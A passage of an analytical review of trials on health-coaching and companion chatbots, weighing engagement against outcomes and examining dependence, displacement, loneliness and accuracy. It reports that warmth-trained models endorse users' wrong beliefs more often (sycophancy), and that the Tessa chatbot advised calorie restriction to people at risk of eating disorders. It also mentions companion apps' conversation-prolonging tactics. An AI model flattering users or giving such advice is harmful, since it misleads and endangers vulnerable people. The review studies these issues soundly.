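| Hofer and colleagues | Messages with or without personality matching | 90; one session | No effect on ratings of individual messages | Not measured |
| Degachi and colleagues | Two personas differing in warmth and formality | 57; one search task | Perceived risk depended on persona together with health literacy | Persona influenced use of source pages |

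The rule of thumb for sample sizes also works in reverse. It gives the smallest effect that a trial comparing two groups has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 4 ÷ √(people per group)

With about 30 people in each group, FitTrack could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more between the two Lauras. That would be a very large effect on exercise for a few jokes and some small talk. Silacci and colleagues' step analysis, with about 32 people per group, had a similar limit. The empathy study compared each of its 13 participants with themselves, which makes better use of a small sample, but 13 is still too few to detect a modest change in something as variable as daily steps.

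A persona will probably affect how much people like a coach more than how much they walk, because walking also depends on weather, work, health and much else. A small trial can therefore easily show that people like the friendlier coach but fail to detect a gain or loss of 300 steps a day.

These trials are more informative about large benefits. FitTrack's results are hard to reconcile with a gain of much more than 900 steps a day from Laura's social behaviour, so the trial would very probably have shown a gain of 2,000. The other two long studies provide weaker limits because they lost so many participants. Silacci and colleagues' step analysis covered fewer than half of the students randomised, and the empathy study's main analysis left out 20 of the 33 people who started, so the results describe people who were willing to keep going.

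## Comparing engagement with outcomes in trials of whole coaching systems

A trial of a complete coaching system can't isolate the effect of a persona, but it can show whether more use and better health go together. They did in only two of six recent trials, and in both the control group had no coaching programme. In three others, people used one programme more than another but didn't get clearly better results. The sixth found no benefit, even though its control group got only children's books.

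### Adding a language model to an existing coach

Jörke and colleagues tested Bloom for four weeks in May and June 2025 with 54 people who wore an Apple Watch. Twenty-six had the full app with its chatbot, Beebo. The other 28 answered the same reflective questions in text boxes, made weekly plans from a menu and got template notifications on the same schedule.

People with Beebo spent 5.6 times as long in the app as people without it, and they also spent more time on the screens that had no chat. Daily use fell in both groups, from about seven minutes to two and a half with Beebo and from two minutes to 12 seconds without it.

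Both groups also exercised more than in the three months before the study, by an average of 13 minutes a day. The increase was two minutes a day smaller with Beebo, but the margin of error was about ten minutes either way. Beebo could therefore have increased weekly exercise by nearly an hour or reduced it by more than an hour. The share of people who reached the recommended 150 minutes a week rose from 31% to 74% with Beebo and from 41% to 71% without it.

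Attitudes changed more. The belief that one's current activity is good for one's health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale with Beebo and by 0.8 without. On daily questionnaires, people's view of themselves as active rose by 0.8 points with Beebo and by 0.3 without. But enjoyment of exercise rose by almost the same amount in both groups (0.3 and 0.2), and people's confidence in their ability to exercise didn't change in either. The researchers ran no significance tests on these answers because they had asked many questions without firm predictions.

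Jörke and colleagues plausibly suggest that changed attitudes may lead to more exercise later, but greater satisfaction with the same amount of exercise is ambiguous. One participant learned that digging in the garden counts as exercise, which could make an active life feel more achievable. Another complained that Beebo "was talking me out of doing the work" by offering easier options. People in both groups mostly credited the app's plans, notifications and growing garden with keeping them on track, and rarely the chat.

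*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-week trial of three versions of a diet-coaching chatbot. The original reads a person's food diary and sends scripted reports on calories and nutrients. In the second version, Llama 3 reworded the scripts. In the third, it also counselled people about problems such as eating under stress. Of the 87 people who joined, 81 finished, with 26 using the original, 27 the second version and 28 the third.

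Before the trial, crowdworkers had preferred the reworded messages about 65% of the time, but rewording made no significant difference to how much people used the chatbot. Use of the counselling version rose slightly, from 4.9 days in the first week to 5.1 in the last, while use of the scripted version fell from 5.3 days to 4.4. This was the only significant difference in nine tests of engagement (*p* = .02). But the chatbot offered counselling every Friday, and that prompt alone might explain an extra day of use. The researchers also paid participants in weekly vouchers and asked them to use the chatbot at least five times a week, which left little room for use to differ between versions.

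The main dietary measure was how far people's intake was from their goals for calories and five nutrients. Of 18 comparisons between groups, one was significant: the counselling group improved more on carbohydrates than the rewording group, though not more than the scripted group. Chance could easily produce one such result in 18. Mood didn't differ significantly between groups. Some users liked the supportive tone, but others found the advice generic. The counselling model had no access to users' food diaries, so it had little information for tailoring its advice.

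### An automated coach and human coaches

Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, compared automated coaching with an established treatment. They recruited 368 American adults who were overweight and had prediabetes, a raised blood sugar level that can lead to type 2 diabetes. They randomly referred each person to a 12-month programme led either by human coaches or by Sweetch, an app that comes with a connected scale.

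Sweetch learns from users' behaviour when to send notifications and what to recommend. It isn't a chatbot, and according to EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*, it did not simulate conversation or a coaching relationship. Any advantage it had in engagement therefore did not come from a friendly persona.

To count as a success, a person had to keep HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, below 6.5% and reach one of three targets:

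- losing at least 5% of their body weight
- losing at least 4% and exercising for at least 150 minutes a week
- lowering HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points

The success rate was 31.7% with the app and 31.9% with human coaches. This was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin here was 15 percentage points, which is generous when only 32% of people succeed with the existing treatment. But the result made even a shortfall of more than 8.2 points unlikely.

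More people started the automated programme than the human-led one (93% against 83%), and they started sooner, after a median of 11 days instead of 26. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, reports that 64% completed the automated programme, compared with 50% of those referred to human coaches. But people rated the human-led programme higher in every area of a 30-item questionnaire, with the largest gap in overall satisfaction. In the app group, 46.5% would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the human-coach group would have preferred the app. Ease of access can apparently raise programme use even when people like the programme less.

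It may seem odd that the higher completion rate brought no extra success, but the expected gain was small. Suppose the two programmes are equally good, and completing either one raises a person's chance of success by 20 percentage points. Then:

extra success = extra completion × benefit of completing = 0.137 × 0.20 = 0.027

That is under three percentage points, and the trial's margin of error was more than nine points either way. A trial would need over 4,500 people in each group to reliably detect an effect that small. So even a real gain in programme use can have a health effect too small for most trials to detect.

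Within the app group, people who used the app more tended to have better results. In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) analysed 151 members of this group. The odds of success were 2.6 times as high for the third who opened the app most (on more than 175 days) as for the third who opened it least (on 49 days or fewer). That estimate was very uncertain (1.1 to 6.0), and use wasn't significantly related to physical activity.

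Lalani and colleagues caution that motivation or early weight loss could explain this link. Half of those surveyed said the scale had helped them reach their goals, but only 29% said the same of the notifications, the part of the programme that relied most on AI.

### Chatbots and little or no coaching

*Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle in primary healthcare settings* (2026) reports a trial with 627 adults in Hong Kong, aged 45 to 75, who had or were at risk of high blood pressure or diabetes. For 12 weeks, they received usual care, either alone or with an automated chatbot. The chatbot group ended up doing 576 more MET-minutes of activity a week than the control group. MET-minutes are the length of an activity multiplied by its intensity, and 576 of them equal nearly two and a half hours of moderate exercise, which is a large effect. The chatbot group also ate about a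 quarter of a portion more fruit and vegetables a day, which is a small effect. The gains were still present at the nine-month follow-up.

The main analysis covered 460 people, fewer than three-quarters of those randomised. Participants also knew which group they were in. If they reported their own exercise and diet, as is usual for these measures, people with the chatbot may have given more favourable answers. Biased reporting is a harder explanation to apply to the fall of about 5 points in systolic blood pressure among people with hypertension, though that result comes from an exploratory analysis. The benefits were larger among people who adhered to the programme, but self-selection could also explain this.

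Symptoms also fell more with Therabot, a chatbot that uses generative AI, than with no treatment. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) describes a trial by Heinz and colleagues of 210 adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a raised risk of an eating disorder. The trial randomly assigned them to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Those given Therabot used it heavily.

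A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are getting nothing yet, and some may put off other efforts to get better while they wait for help. The trial is good evidence that access to Therabot is better than waiting, but it can't show whether the therapy or simply having something to talk to made the difference.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, summarises a less encouraging trial. It enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minorities in the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got a maternal health chatbot based on generative AI, and half got a children's book each month. After a year, the differences between the groups were close to zero:

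| Measure | Average difference, chatbot minus books | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7, 0–21) | 0.10 | −0.77 to 0.96 |
| Depression (PHQ-9, 0–27) | −0.23 | −1.05 to 0.59 |

Negative numbers favour the chatbot. Given the intervals, an average benefit of much more than one point on either scale is unlikely. Among people with the chatbot, those who used it more slept longer but were more anxious. Anxious people may have asked it more questions, or its answers may have made users worry.

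### Four possible patterns

A coaching system can raise engagement, outcomes, both, or neither. The diet trial appears twice in this table because its two language-model versions had different results.

| Comparison | People and duration | Engagement | Main outcome | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong chatbot or usual care | 627 randomised, 460 analysed; 12 weeks, with a nine-month follow-up | Control group had no chatbot | More exercise, slightly better diet | Both rose |
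| Therabot or waiting list | 210; four weeks | High use; control group had no chatbot | Larger fall in symptoms | Both rose |
| Bloom with or without the language model | 54; four weeks | 5.6 times as much time in the app | No clear difference in activity | Only engagement rose |
| Automated or human diabetes coaching | 368; 12 months | More people started and finished | Same success rate | Only engagement rose |
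| Diet chatbot with counselling or scripted | 54 of the trial's 81; seven weeks | Days of use held up better | No significant difference in diet or mood | Only engagement rose, and only slightly |
| Diet chatbot with rewording or scripted | 53 of the trial's 81; seven weeks | No significant difference | No significant difference in diet or mood | Neither rose |
| Maternal chatbot or children's books | 400; 12 months | Control group had no chatbot | No difference in anxiety or depression | No benefit; engagement not comparable |

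Six trials are too few, and too different, to estimate how common each pattern is. When the control group has no chatbot, any use at all counts as a rise in engagement, so a result of "both rose" can't show that a more engaging version would have worked better. Testing that requires a trial that compares two programmes people can use to different degrees. In the three trials that did this, people used one programme more than the other, but none found a clear improvement in the main outcome.

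No trial found better outcomes without more engagement, though this could happen if, for example, a coach helped someone make a good plan in five minutes instead of twenty. Lalani and colleagues also point out that a notification can influence people who never open the app, which their measure of engagement would miss.

### Testing the explanations for a missing benefit

The best explanation for the diabetes result is a strong control group, because matching human coaches is harder than improving on usual care. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes a six-month trial in which an automated coaching programme called Alive-PD did better than usual care. HbA1c fell by 0.26 percentage points with the programme and by 0.18 with usual care, and weight also fell more with the programme.

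The same explanation fits Bloom reasonably well. The control group had plans, reminders and a garden, and became much more active. However, the study had no untreated group, paid participants and took place in late spring, so the app may not have caused all of the increase.

The explanation that a strong control hid the benefit doesn't fit the diet trial. Users of the scripted chatbot began 22.0% away from their calorie goals and ended 21.3% away, so the language model had plenty of room to do better. The control in the maternal trial was a monthly children's book, which can't have hidden much benefit. A benefit can also show up against a strong control. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that distressed students who used a conversational AI were less anxious after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy.

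Bloom's trial may have been too short to show a benefit. Relative to the control group, daily steps with Beebo improved by 229 a week, with a margin of error of about 270. If that trend were real and continued, people with Beebo would eventually walk more. But their time in the app had already fallen by about two-thirds, so a later benefit would probably have to come from new habits or attitudes rather than more coaching. Li and colleagues chose seven weeks because of funding, and acknowledge that nobody knows how long this kind of counselling takes to change a diet. The maternal trial lasted a year, so lack of time is a poor explanation for its results.

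An outcome measure can also be insensitive, especially if most people start with few symptoms. Someone with a starting depression score of 2 can't improve by 5 points. The maternal trial recruited people because they were pregnant or had a young baby, not because they were depressed. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* describes a 30-person pilot, with the same kind of control group, in which anxiety and depression scores were low from the start. If the larger trial's participants were similar, the chatbot could have helped the minority with serious symptoms without changing the average much. Therabot's trial had more room for improvement because it recruited people who already had symptoms or were at risk.

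The remaining possibility is that the core programme doesn't work, at least for the outcome measured. The chatbot in the maternal trial was probably a later version of Rosie, because the trial closely resembles the Rosie pilots. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers* describes Rosie as a source of answers about pregnancy, parenting and child development. Such answers may be useful without treating depression. *Mental Health Chatbot Woebot Shown to Help with Postpartum Depression and Anxiety* (Shroff, 2025) reports that Woebot, which teaches therapy techniques, helped with both conditions. But that trial compared Woebot with a waiting list, so the different results may come from the programme, the control group or both.

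A persona can't make an ineffective programme work, because doing more of an exercise that has no effect won't help. The change in the control group helps distinguish an ineffective programme from a control that also works. In Bloom, both groups improved a great deal, so the basic app may have produced most of the improvement. In the diet trial, neither the scripted programme nor the additions changed eating much, so the developers probably need to make the programme more effective before they try to make it more engaging.

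### No benefit is not the same as harm

To show that a coach harms people, a trial must find that they did worse with it than they would have done without it. Failing to find a benefit is not enough, because a non-significant result can be compatible with both benefit and harm. Bloom's trial, for example, is compatible with either a useful gain in exercise or a similar loss, so it doesn't show that Beebo encouraged or discouraged exercise.

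The maternal trial is more informative. Its confidence intervals make both a large average benefit and a large average harm unlikely. The chatbot probably didn't raise average anxiety scores by more than one point or average depression scores by more than about 0.6. It could still have harmed a few people without changing the averages much. If it had raised depression scores by 4 points in ten of the 200 people who had the chatbot, the group's average would have risen by only 0.2 points.

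Participants in that trial who were pregnant when they joined reported more complications if they had the chatbot, but the difference disappeared when the researchers analysed changes over time. This was one of several secondary results, and it relied on participants' own reports. A chatbot that explains complications might also make people more likely to recognise and report them. The result is a reason to check for complications in the next trial, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot caused them.

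Finding no difference between two treatments can be good news. The diabetes app worked as well as an established treatment, needed no human coaches, and let people start about two weeks sooner. Where there are too few human coaches, an equally effective automated one could help more people.

### What an ineffective coach still costs

Even a harmless coach takes up users' time. If use declined steadily over the four weeks of Bloom's trial, the average person with Beebo spent a little over two hours in the app, compared with about half an hour for the average person without Beebo. The extra hour and a half brought no measurable gain in exercise, though the change in attitudes may have been worth the time.

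Google's coach also costs about $120 a year. A health service that buys a coach for thousands of patients has less to spend on other care, whether or not the patients enjoy using it.

Missed treatment could matter far more. Suppose 100 people with depression would otherwise see a therapist, and therapy would cure 30 of them who wouldn't recover on their own. Now suppose 40 of the 100 put off therapy because they like using a chatbot that gives no harmful advice but has no effect on their depression. On average, 12 people who would have recovered with therapy stay depressed.

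The maternal trial offers some reassurance on this point, because it found no significant difference in postpartum check-ups or emergency visits, but it didn't show whether people with depression delayed therapy. The diabetes trial couldn't show whether an app displaces other help, because it barred participants from joining other structured lifestyle programmes. A trial comparing the app with a waiting list would miss the 12 people in the example, because it would have no group that went to therapy.

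## Looking for signs of harm to users

A coach's friendlier manner could plausibly lead to harm by four routes, and each would leave different signs.

| Route | How friendliness could contribute | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | People come to want the conversations for their own sake | Distress when the coach is unavailable; failed attempts to cut down; use that continues after it has stopped being enjoyable |
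| Displacement | People give the coach time and confidences that would have gone to friends, family or a doctor | Less time with other people; postponed appointments |
| Misplaced trust | The coach avoids disagreeing with people, or they like it too much to check what it tells them | Wrong answers in tests of the coach; users who act on them |
| Over-exercise or restrictive eating | The coach praises effort and weight loss that have become excessive | Exercise despite illness or injury; skipped meals; guilt about rest days |

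Most of the evidence on dependence and displacement comes from general assistants such as ChatGPT and from companion assistants, which companies design for people to treat as friends or partners.

### Dependence in the MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that MIT ran with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. American adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive and responsive voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

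Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, socialising with other people, "emotional dependence" (distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and "problematic use" (compulsive use that damages other parts of life). The differences below appear to be in points on each scale. All are adjusted for people's earlier scores, and differences between the assigned conditions are also adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day.

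| Comparison | Who decided | Loneliness (1–4) | Socialising (0–5) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging voice or text | Researchers, at random | −0.03 | +0.03, not significant | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Neutral voice or text | Researchers, at random | −0.04 | No significant difference reported | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Personal topics or free choice | Researchers, at random | +0.03 | No significant difference reported | −0.06 | −0.03 |
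| One standard deviation more daily use | Participants | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

People with the engaging voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people with text who used it for the same amount of time. They spent longer with it (6.2 minutes a day, against 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text), and people who spent longer were more dependent. Together, these results don't show that the engaging voice made people dependent.

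The link with heavy use is only a correlation, because people chose how long to talk. The design therefore can't establish that daily use "impacts" loneliness, although one of the paper's headings uses that word.

The results for the voices are not purely experimental either. The voice influenced how long people talked, so results adjusted for time leave out any harm the engaging voice did by keeping people talking. An unadjusted comparison would show the voice's total effect, which is what matters to somebody choosing a persona.

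All of these differences are small. Daily use one standard deviation higher was associated with dependence about a seventh of a standard deviation higher, and the average dependence score was only 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. But the researchers took the starting scores for dependence and problematic use after the first week, so the analysis would miss any rise during that week.

The trial enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981. The researchers excluded, for example, those who missed three daily sessions in a row, so the results describe people willing to talk to a chatbot almost every day. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but there was no group without a chatbot for comparison, so the time of year could explain the change.

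### Heavy users outside the trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) pairs the trial with the same collaboration's study of ordinary ChatGPT use. A language model scanned more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, and no person read them. Another 4,076 users answered a short survey.

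Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed a given cue. Cues were common only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. Over three months, rates stayed level or fell for most users but rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused the rise.

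The study also contains an example of self-selection. In ordinary use, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users showed no clear increase in emotional cues. Apparently, people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The same could happen with personas, because users who pick the warmest character may already differ from those who pick the plainest.

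In the trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer tended to socialise less by the end than at the start (*r* = −0.22), a link that accounts for about 5% of the variation. Those who began with less social contact used it slightly more (*r* = −0.09). That starting difference seems too weak to explain the whole link, but a breakup or a lost job during the month could have both increased chatbot use and reduced social contact.

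### Five levels of relationship-seeking

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about a persona in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, because they varied the chatbot's manner directly. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open language model, that produces "relationship-seeking" behaviour, including humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern at different strengths to make five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to intensely warm.

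Researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal problems or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions more. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed. A one-session test of a coach's persona could therefore greatly overstate its lasting appeal.

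Users of the warm versions did, however, show more signs of attachment. They were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap grew slightly over the month. They also expressed more interest in future AI companionship, by 5.8 points. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and the warmest version put some people off.

For 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "liking" and "wanting", which can be an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal problems.

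"Dependency" is a strong word for two trends in questionnaire answers. People liked the warm versions more at the start, so those ratings had further to fall. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, and people often feel sad when something pleasant ends. The participants weren't trying and failing to stop using the chatbot. The researchers also tested behaviour by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44% did, but the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall.

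The wellbeing results are clearer than in most coaching trials because so many people took part. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the warm and cold versions, with a margin of error of 0.05. Social health was 0.04 standard deviations higher with the warm versions, with a margin of error of 0.06. Four weeks of warmth had almost no average effect on wellbeing, although a few people could still have fared badly.

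The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal problems ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues suggest that they missed a benefit rather than declined, because they did about as well as a group in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

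Kumar and colleagues left memory out of Mindy as a precaution, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial memory had little effect on most measures. People in that trial who talked to a warm chatbot without memory still thought it was more personalised than a cold one. Removing memory may therefore protect users less than designers hope.

### Displacement of other people

An assistant can take the place of human contact without being a companion. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. Most of them (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

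Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks than among those who continued, and those who stopped also saw more people in person. Some said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from ChatGPT. Their mood and broader wellbeing did not improve significantly, and their working hours did not change significantly.

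This is some of the best evidence for displacement because people were randomly assigned to stop using AI. But they knew they had given it up, so they may have made a special effort to see others or expected to feel better. The abstract reports more time spent socialising, but the average difference between the groups was not significant (*p* = .077). The gap between them did grow significantly from day to day.

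Two weeks after the experiment, loneliness was still reduced by 0.16 standard deviations. That figure is less reliable because 76% of the two-week group answered the questionnaire at that point, compared with only 66% of the one-day group. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but people who used it for more minutes a day did not benefit more, which is hard to explain as a simple dose effect.

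A friendly persona also can't be the main explanation, since people mostly used ChatGPT for work and information. If a health-coaching chatbot replaces a conversation with a knowledgeable friend, a plain chatbot might do so as easily as a friendly one.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service built around personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

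The paper presents this as a pathway from chatbots to isolation to lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured the last part of the pathway at a single point in time, so isolation could equally have led people to chatbots. People's initial involvement did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later, and the indirect links were only about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Even these small figures are uncertain because almost two-thirds of the original participants were missing.

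Displacement of human contact may matter most for people who have few others to talk to. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with limited social networks had lower wellbeing if they sought emotional support from AI companions. Isolated people with low wellbeing also have the strongest reason to seek a companion, so the low wellbeing may have come first.

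Displaced care is a separate matter from displaced friendship, and the maternal trial's reassuring result on postpartum check-ups covers only part of it.

### Loneliness as cause and effect

These correlations can be misleading. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely. Half of them use a companion app, as do a tenth of the other 800. Of the 180 users, 100 (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 (12%) of the 820 non-users. Users are more than four times as likely to be lonely, even though the app has had no effect on anyone.

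If the app relieves the loneliness of 30 of its 100 lonely users, 39% of all users are still lonely, more than three times the rate among non-users. A survey comparing the two groups would therefore make the app look harmful even though it helped.

Following people over time helps show whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use, but it doesn't fully settle the question. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social use of chatbots predicted an increase in loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Each may lead to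 the other, but the result depends on the questionnaire, and the researchers warn that their analyses were exploratory.

Experiments have also found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. The 2024 version describes comparisons with watching videos and doing nothing, as well as a seven-day study. This relief matters, especially to someone with nobody to call. But a study that measures loneliness just before and after a chat, or follows people for a week, can't show whether they see less of their friends six months later.

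*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a longer experiment that assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This suggests that returning every day is a poor sign of emotional attachment, since few people become emotionally attached to word games.

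A chatbot can also bring users short-term relief but long-term harm. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports that companions improved users' mental health but may have weakened their relationships with other people. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes a similar pattern over time, based on a study that combined social media data with users' own accounts. Both findings are less certain than those of a long randomised trial would be, but they are reasons to ask users about their contact with other people separately from their mood.

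### Warmth and wrong answers

A warm manner could also make a chatbot less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five language models. They used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same, then trained each model on the rewritten replies. They asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions, which had known correct answers.

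| Test | Increase in wrong answers after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |
| All four tests, adjusted average | 7.4 |
| The same, when the user mentioned feeling sad | 11.9 |
| The same, when the user stated a wrong belief | 11.0 |

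The abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, which must refer to particular models or conditions, because the average increase on each of the four tests is below 10. Even so, an increase of 7.4 points is large when the original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test.

The researchers also gave good evidence that warmth was the cause. When they trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Most of the warm models still did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

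The effect of sadness is especially relevant to coaching because people often tell a health coach that they feel tired, guilty or discouraged. If they also have a mistaken idea about food or exercise, a chatbot that tends not to contradict them could endorse it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the team's own summary, gives the example of the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models identify this as a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

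Many coaches get their persona from written instructions rather than extra training. Ibrahim and colleagues tested such instructions on three models and found that accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than with extra training. When the user had stated a wrong belief, though, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in another. All the models date from 2024, so newer ones may combine warmth and accuracy better. A developer would have to test the particular coach to find out.

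Wrong answers cause harm only if people act on them, and these experiments had no human users. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted badly justified moral advice. People evidently don't believe everything a chatbot tells them, but warm models can give wrong answers that sound reasonable. This is more worrying because Degachi and colleagues found that a persona can influence how often people open the sources.

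### Over-exercise and restrictive eating

The best-known failure in this area was that of Tessa, a health chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered to people at risk of eating disorders. Tessa began as a scripted programme, and an earlier randomised trial had found that it modestly reduced women's concerns about weight and shape.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had recommended counting calories, eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned and weighing herself every week. The charity took Tessa offline soon afterwards. Cass, which operated Tessa, had added generative AI features, so people were no longer using the version that researchers had tested.

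Much of Tessa's advice would have been unremarkable in a weight-loss programme, but it was dangerous for the people reading it. A friendly manner could make the same mistake harder to notice, though nothing in the case suggests that Tessa's manner was to blame. Someone who writes, "I feel awful about dinner, so I'm skipping meals tomorrow," expresses both sadness and a harmful belief, and Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models were particularly unreliable with that combination.

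Praise could do similar damage even when the coach gets no facts wrong. A runner with a sore knee might go out every day because the coach celebrates an unbroken record. The runner finishes every session, exercises more and loses weight, so programme use, behaviour and even the health outcome all appear to be improving. Harm from dependence or displacement might show up as a poor result for wellbeing, but the usual measures would record this harm as success.

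Small trials are unlikely to detect rare harms. If a coach led one user in 100 to start restricting food, a trial with 26 users, like Bloom's, would have a 77% chance of including no such case. A filter that checks one reply at a time, like Bloom's, could also approve 30 compliments that each sound reasonable, even though the user receiving them was exercising far too much.

### Do the findings apply to a narrow coach?

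Studies of companions and general assistants are relevant to health coaches with short sessions, because the sessions in the largest experiments were short too. People in Fang and colleagues' trial used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, and those in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked for five to ten minutes each weekday. People with Beebo spent about as long in the Bloom app on average. A coach that checks in every day therefore provides enough contact for some attachment to form.

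A narrow topic doesn't prevent attachment. FitTrack's Laura talked mostly about exercise, yet three users pleaded with the researchers to keep her running. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the link between heavy use and dependence was stronger for people assigned impersonal topics than for those who chose their own topics. Still, a coach that sticks to its task avoids much of the emotional conversation that seemed to increase the risk in Kirk and colleagues' trial. It also doesn't need the tactics that some companion apps use to prolong conversations.

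The number of sessions probably matters more than their length. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial in which people used a chatbot once to rethink their beliefs about a breakup. It reduced their distress compared with people who only answered questionnaires, and the effect outlasted the session. A single conversation leaves little opportunity for dependence. In Kirk and colleagues' study, people who talked to a warm chatbot only once were no keener on AI companionship a month later than those who had talked to a cold one.

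A coach can also encourage users to interact with other people. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot called Sunnie, on 486 American students. Sunnie holds brief conversations and then suggests activities, some involving other people, such as complimenting somebody. Over six weeks, the sense of belonging grew among students with the app, and their loneliness fell slightly more than that of students on a waiting list. Depression, anxiety and stress didn't change significantly.

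This is encouraging because Sunnie has a friendly persona and a limited task, and students used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week. But two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and another advises it and holds shares. Most of the significant results had *p* values between .03 and .05, which is weak evidence when a trial measures so many outcomes.

The figure for app use is also odd. Students used the app an average of 3.49 days a week, with a standard deviation of 3.46. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 3.50, which would require every student to use the app either every day or never. Either almost all the students fell into those two groups, or the figure is wrong.

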